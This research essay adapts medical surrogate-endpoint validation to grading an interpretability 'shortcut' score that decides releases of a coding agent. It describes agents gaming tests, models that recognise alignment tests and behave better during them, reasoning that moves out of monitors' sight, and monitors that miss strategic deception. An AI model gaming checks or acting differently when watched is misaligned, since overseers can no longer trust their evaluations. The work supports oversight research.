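Weir and Taylor report that 29 of 73 health technology assessment agencies had guidance that mentioned surrogates, and that only Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) discussed numerical cut-offs. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) proposed cut-offs for *R*, the correlation across trials between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. A correlation is high if its lower confidence limit is at least 0.85, and a correlation of 0.7 or less is low. The values 0.85 and 0.7 correspond to an *R²_trial*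 of 0.72 and 0.49.

If the correlation is neither high nor low, IQWiG falls back on the surrogate threshold effect. It checks whether the whole confidence interval for a new treatment's effect on the surrogate lies above that threshold. The conclusion also depends on the reliability of the validation study, and IQWiG calls it proof, an indication or a hint, in descending order of certainty. The table gives the most that an effect on the surrogate can establish:

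| Reliability of the validation study | High correlation | Medium, 95% interval above the threshold | Medium, only 80% interval above it | Low correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | proof | proof | indication | nothing |
| Limited | indication | indication | hint | nothing |
| Moderate | hint | hint | nothing | nothing |
| Low | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

In the earlier example with six invented updates to the coding agent, the correlation of 0.88 would not count as high because its confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.98. The "shortcut" score had to fall by 8.4 points before one could confidently predict less gaming. Suppose a seventh update lowers the score by 10 points. The 95% interval for that drop, from 8.0 to 12.0, extends below 8.4, but the 80% interval, from 8.7 to 11.3, does not. If the validation study was highly reliable, the overseer has an indication that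 the update reduces gaming. If its reliability was limited, they have a hint, and if it was moderate, they have neither.

The reliability grade matters because a high correlation is easy to obtain from the wrong record. The earlier label, which recorded only whether the training data were good or harmful, would pass IQWiG's cut-off, with a correlation of 0.96 and a lower confidence limit of about 0.92 if the 24 runs are treated as independent. IQWiG's reliability criteria include a recognised method, robustness checks, systematic data collection, clear endpoints, and a sufficiently narrow range of patients and treatments. A record that mixed good and harmful training data would probably be too broad to meet the last criterion.

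Few medical studies meet these criteria either. IQWiG examined 15 publications on colon cancer and 6 on breast cancer, and none consistently met recognised standards. In early colon cancer, two studies found a high correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival, but IQWiG judged them not reliable enough to prove that disease-free survival was a valid surrogate.

Some of the difficulty comes from the cut-offs. If the true correlation is exactly 0.85, the lower limit of a 95% interval will exceed 0.85 in only about one in 40 studies, however large they are. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated surrogates with a correlation of 0.85 and found that the threshold method succeeded more often. But with five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut both hazards by 30%, that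 method gave proof only about 40% of the time. Buch and Schönstein work for a drug company, which would benefit from looser rules, but their point that five trials are too few is hard to dispute.

### A protocol for the "shortcut" study

Researchers who choose the endpoint after seeing the results can make almost any surrogate look good. Medical researchers therefore write a protocol first. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, list nine items that a protocol should contain when a trial's main outcome is a surrogate. They based the list on a literature review, a survey of trial investigators, statisticians, patients, regulators and others, and a consensus meeting. It covers trials that *use* a surrogate and leaves open how to validate one, but it also works well as a template for the "shortcut"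 study:

| What the protocol should state | Possible entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and for what | the average "shortcut" score, in place of the rate of gaming |
| Why the researchers use a surrogate | gaming is rare in ordinary use and hard to spot |
| Which other surrogates they considered | a monitor that reads the agent's text; the gaming rate on corrupted tests |
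| Evidence of validity, including for this context | evidence for ordinary fine-tuning, none for training against the probe |
| Whether the sample size relates to an effect large enough to predict a benefit | enough tasks to tell whether the score has fallen past the threshold |
| Plans to verify the effect on the target outcome | random audits after release |
| Whether the design can capture harms | the score may miss sabotage and new kinds of cheating |
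| Whether and how participants will learn that the trial relies on a surrogate | a notice to the people who approve and use the new version |
| Who will have access to the data | anyone can download scores and decisions for every run |

Manyara and colleagues found no published protocol that told participants about the surrogate, so they adapted one as an example. An AI developer could easily leave out the same item, and users would not know that it had based a release on a score.

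The protocol should begin with the context of use. For the coding agent, it might read: *The average "shortcut" score on 1,000 programming tasks helps choose between two versions of the same agent, where the newer version has had one more round of ordinary fine-tuning and nobody has trained either version against the probe.* This limits P4, the premise that the old relation will hold for the next change, to a class of changes the study can sample. A new base model or new tools would require a new study.

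The study also needs a decision measure. It can count attempts to game the tests, as Jiang and colleagues did, with judges who don't know the score or which version did the work. To observe enough gaming, it would need problems with corrupted tests, like those Meek and colleagues used. But gaming on corrupted tests is itself a surrogate for gaming in ordinary use, where the agent may behave differently.

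*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes behavioural tests that failed in this way. The rate of misalignment fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. After researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate was about 8%. A validation study that relied on the tests without this change to the model would have recorded no bad decisions at any concept score. A validation study should therefore include tasks from real use and check whether the agent recognises the other tasks as tests.

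### Tests on one version of the agent

Some of the tests need only one version of the agent, so it makes sense to run them before paying for any training.

Researchers can begin testing P1, that the score measures the concept it is named after, by comparing the probe with probes fitted to 100 randomised copies of the network and with a classifier that uses only the text. Passing this test would not establish P1, because a trained network could have learned a different concept that usually occurs with shortcuts.

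Paired inputs help to separate such concepts. The tasks in one set of pairs differ only in whether a shortcut is available, and those in a second set differ only in whether the user asks for an honest change to the test file. A "shortcut" score should usually rise in the first set and stay about the same in the second. If it rises in both, it probably measures edits to test files. Researchers can also use the first set to test P2, that the score predicts the decision, by running each task many times and checking whether gaming rises most in the pairs where the score rises most.

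To test whether a change affects the decision through the concept (P3), researchers edit the concept both with and without the change, using the controls described earlier. A new system prompt is the easiest change to start with.

A failure at this point need not end the study. A good record on past updates could still support the score for ordinary fine-tuning, though not for a new kind of change. The protocol should state in advance how each result will affect the grade, because a team that has already built the monitor will be tempted to explain away a failure.

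### Many fine-tuning runs, with some held out

P4 needs many comparisons between versions. Researchers can make them by fine-tuning the agent repeatedly on different ordinary datasets and measuring how the score and the gaming rate change each time. As before, they should take the score from one half of the tasks and count gaming on the other half.

A study needs many more runs to meet IQWiG's cut-off if the surrogate is weaker. If the observed correlation is 0.95, its lower confidence limit reaches 0.85 with about 15 runs. If the correlation is 0.90, the study needs about 86 runs, and if it is 0.87, about 650. These figures assume that both effects are measured without error. With 1,000 tasks per arm, a gaming rate near 25%, and true effects that typically vary by 5 percentage points, about 87% of the variance in the measured effects on gaming would come from differences in the true effects.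 The rest would be noise, and the study would need some correction for it.

A good fit to past runs may not carry over to new ones. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a companion checklist for finished trials, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) consider it essential to test a surrogate's predictions on trials that were not used to fit the model. For the coding agent, researchers should test on whole datasets that were held out, not just on new random seeds.

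The team then sets a decision threshold, the drop in the score it will require before releasing an update without further tests of behaviour. It should choose an acceptable error rate, calculate the threshold from the fitted runs, and only then look at the held-out runs. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes a similar early step for drugs, in which the agency and a company meet to discuss a new surrogate and what evidence is missing. An AI developer could ask an outside reviewer to approve the threshold before anyone opens the held-out data.

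Testing the release rule takes many more runs than establishing the correlation, because only runs that pass the threshold provide information about the rule's errors. In Schultzberg's example with an *R²_trial* of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95), 27% of changes qualified for release. At that rate, about 16 of 60 held-out runs would qualify. Even if gaming fell in all 16, the rule's true error rate could be as high as 17%. To lower that limit to 5%, the researchers would need about 60 qualifying runs without an error, which would take about 220 held-out runs.

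The 15 runs to fit the relation bring the total to 235. With 1,000 tasks in each of two arms, researchers would have to check 470,000 tasks, nearly three times as many as Jiang and colleagues collected. The overseer in the first section would need to check the same number to detect that one update had doubled gaming from 1 task in 10,000. The validation study also requires all the fine-tuning, although its tasks should be easier to check because the researchers planted the faults in the tests. It therefore saves work only if its results are used for several updates.

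### No bad decisions in 3,000 cases

After release, random audits of released and rejected versions continue to test P4. If the team also uses the score as an alarm, it needs to check cases where the alarm did not go off, which tests P2 on new data.

Suppose that auditors check 3,000 random unflagged tasks and find no gaming. If the true rate of gaming among such tasks is *p*, the probability of this result is *(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰*. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

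*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.001*

If the auditors find no gamed tasks, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000. For any large sample with no bad cases, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases inspected. If the auditors find one gamed task, the limit rises to about 1 in 630. If they find none but would recognise only 80% of the gamed tasks they inspect, the limit is about 1 in 800.

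This is reassuring if the overseer worries about an agent that cheats on 1 task in 100, but it is almost no evidence about one that cheats on 1 in 10,000. Even if the alarm were disconnected, a random sample of 3,000 tasks from that second agent would contain no cheating 74% of the time. The auditors would need about 30,000 clean tasks to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, and a dangerous decision such as sabotage may be rarer still.

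### Present practice

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a human-defined concept through this whole design. Researchers have done most of its parts separately. They have compared probes with randomised networks, edited a hacking direction in a coding model, followed persona features across fine-tuning runs, and retested old probes on updated models. But they used different concepts and models, so their combined results don't validate any one score.

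Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

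*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated the findings with independent methods.

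This is a sensible use of an unvalidated measure. If a description is wrong, investigators lose some time, and another method may expose the mistake. The team's warning about its production monitors serves as an informal grade, which suits an alarm backed up by other checks. If Anthropic wanted to choose between two versions of Claude by how often such descriptions mention cheating, it would also need the record of fine-tuning runs. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious in its *Technical primer* (2026), which notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

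Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also turned from explaining whole networks to practical problems. It wants researchers to measure progress on a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks a larger goal, such as evaluating future models. The team adopted this approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but found it hard to tell what a better reconstruction was useful for. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would work better on new kinds of data, but when it tried practical tasks, this proved mostly false.

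A proxy task is also a surrogate, in this case for research progress. Google DeepMind judges it by whether success would convince researchers that they had moved towards the larger goal, which is close to the "reasonably likely" grade. Proxy tasks can't yet meet the higher grade, because the goal usually concerns future models and nobody can measure effects on it. The team acknowledges the danger of optimising for the proxy. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so does perfectly on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. The team recommends searching regularly for such gaps, which is good advice for P1 but can't replace held-out updates as a test of P4.

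### Whether an imperfect score is better than none

Sceptics can reasonably object that a bad metric misleads more than none, because an overseer who sees a falling score may stop looking for problems they would otherwise know they hadn't ruled out. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 medical trials in which 62% of those with surrogate endpoints reported a positive effect, compared with 37% of those with outcomes that matter to patients. The effects on surrogates were also 28 to 48% larger on average. The two groups tested different treatments, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that people who judge treatments by surrogates will often overestimate the benefits. The money for 235 fine-tuning runs could also pay for more direct checks of behaviour.

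Developers have to make release decisions whether or not they have a good measure. If they ignore activations, they will rely on tests that a model may recognise and on written reasoning that is becoming less informative. These are also surrogates, and often nobody has graded them. Direct checks are not enough for decisions that occur once in 100,000 tasks. IQWiG's middle grades suit this situation, since a hint can justify further investigation but not approval.

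Stating the grade helps only if it appears wherever the score is reported. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 reports with a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid. A "shortcut" score could similarly start as tentative evidence in a technical report and later appear on a dashboard as confirmation that the model isn't using a shortcut.

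The objection therefore seems right about scores that replace other checks, but much weaker about scores that add to them. If a score is graded as a hint, a developer could reasonably delay a release because the score had risen, but should not shorten the behavioural tests because it had fallen. Under this rule, some harmless versions would wait for extra testing. But those tests would show how often the score had been wrong, as long as the developer tested some versions with falling scores just as thoroughly.
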